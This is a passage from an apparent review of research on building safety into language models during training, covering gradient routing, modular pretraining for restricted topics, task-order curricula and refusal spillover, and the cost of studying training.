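The researchers also tested the method on virology in a model with 0.7 billion weights. Deleting the reserved part at first damaged predictions of ordinary text even more than predictions of virology. After they briefly retrained the model on ordinary text and then on two virology examples, its loss on virology was 0.18 higher than before the deletion, and its loss on ordinary text was 0.03 higher.

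*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) scaled a related method up to 5 billion weights. Each restricted topic had its own small module, so that a company could switch on virology for a vaccine laboratory and off for everyone else. With complete labels, the results closely matched those of separately filtered models, but a simpler method, training small adapters on top of a filtered model, worked about as well. With half the labels missing, switching off a module left a model with 800 million weights about as good at the restricted topics as an ordinary model 60 per cent of the way through training. Filtering worked less well, leaving the model about as good as an ordinary one 85 per cent of the way through. Roland and colleagues ran their largest models only once and did not test whether the separation survives the later training that turns a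 language model into an assistant.

Gradient routing works best while a model is still learning the relevant knowledge. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tried to move hazardous knowledge within a model that had already learned it. Masking gradients kept new knowledge out of the original parts but didn't remove what was already there, so the researchers had to add other methods to force some of it out.

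### Changing the order of tasks

Developers can also influence how a model organises its skills without reserving any part of it. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last token of a short string. The model had to work out which token to copy from four examples. Some models saw the two tasks equally often throughout training. For others, 90 per cent of the early training examples involved copying the last token, and the mixture gradually became even.

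All 100 models with the uneven start learned to handle new strings, compared with 22 of the 100 others. The researchers then removed the second layer's attention from the models that had succeeded:

| Mixture of tasks in training | Accuracy on first token | Accuracy on last token |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven at first | 2.1% | 99.1% |
| Even throughout | 51.9% | 42.9% |

The uneven start had produced largely separate circuits, while the even mixture had produced a shared one. When the researchers fine-tuned the models to refuse one of the tasks, those with a shared circuit also began to refuse the other, but those with separate circuits mostly did not. Activation patching showed that the refusal used the same components as the original task, which explained the difference.

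This is the clearest case here of circuit analysis explaining the effect of a training choice. The main comparison includes only the 22 evenly trained models that succeeded, and these may be unusual, although the researchers report a replication with more runs. Across many other training settings, they also found that refusals spilled over less in models with more specialised circuits. It is unclear whether any of this holds in a large model, which learns thousands of overlapping skills from text that isn't sorted into tasks.

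The other design methods need even less knowledge of circuits. Data filtering only changes what the model is trained on. Gradient routing determines where in the model knowledge is stored, but developers don't have to know how the model uses it. Olsson and colleagues did base their smeared keys on a known circuit, but they did so to test an explanation.

Designing models to have whatever properties we choose is still far off, even when the properties are easy to state. Biderman and colleagues give the example of an image generator that should show women in each profession in proportion to their actual share of it. Training on data with the real proportions doesn't achieve this, and no known training method does.

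### Is it worth the effort?

The success of these methods partly supports the view that AI can progress through engineering without a deeper theory, which Biderman and colleagues reject. O'Brien and colleagues kept a model from learning some biology without needing to know how it stores biology. Biderman and colleagues argue that without theory, developers can't anticipate failures or know whether a fix will work in the next, larger model. Their comparison with aviation partly supports both views, because the Wright brothers succeeded by carefully measuring lift and drag before there was a full theory. Aoyama and colleagues' formula is a similar kind of measurement, and could be useful long before anyone derives it from first principles.

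A stronger objection is that a developer who finds a problem in a finished model can usually fine-tune it or filter its outputs much sooner than train a replacement. Biderman and colleagues accept that such fixes are often necessary, but point out that they fail easily. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can undo safety training. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 mostly drew chief executives as white men, the company quietly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which varied the pictures but left the model's bias in place. Safeguards built in from the start are especially valuable for models with public weights, because anyone can retrain them. The weakness of later fixes matters less when a company keeps the weights private, because it can also monitor what goes in and out.

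Studying training is also expensive. At two bytes per weight, one copy of a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes, so saving 154 checkpoints, as Pythia did, would require about 300 terabytes. Retraining costs more than storage. Each time researchers repeat the last 21 per cent of a run, as the Pythia researchers did, it costs about a fifth as much as the original training. Only a frontier model's developer could repeat part of its training in this way.

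Outside researchers often lack even the checkpoints. Aoyama and colleagues found that Pythia was the only public model family with checkpoints early enough to show when induction heads form. The first OLMo checkpoint came after 4 billion tokens, when the heads had probably already formed. Companies may also keep successful methods to themselves. According to Barez and colleagues, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models are substantially harder to fine-tune than comparable models, but OpenAI has not fully disclosed how it trained them. Other researchers can measure this resistance in the finished models, but they can't rerun the training to find the cause.
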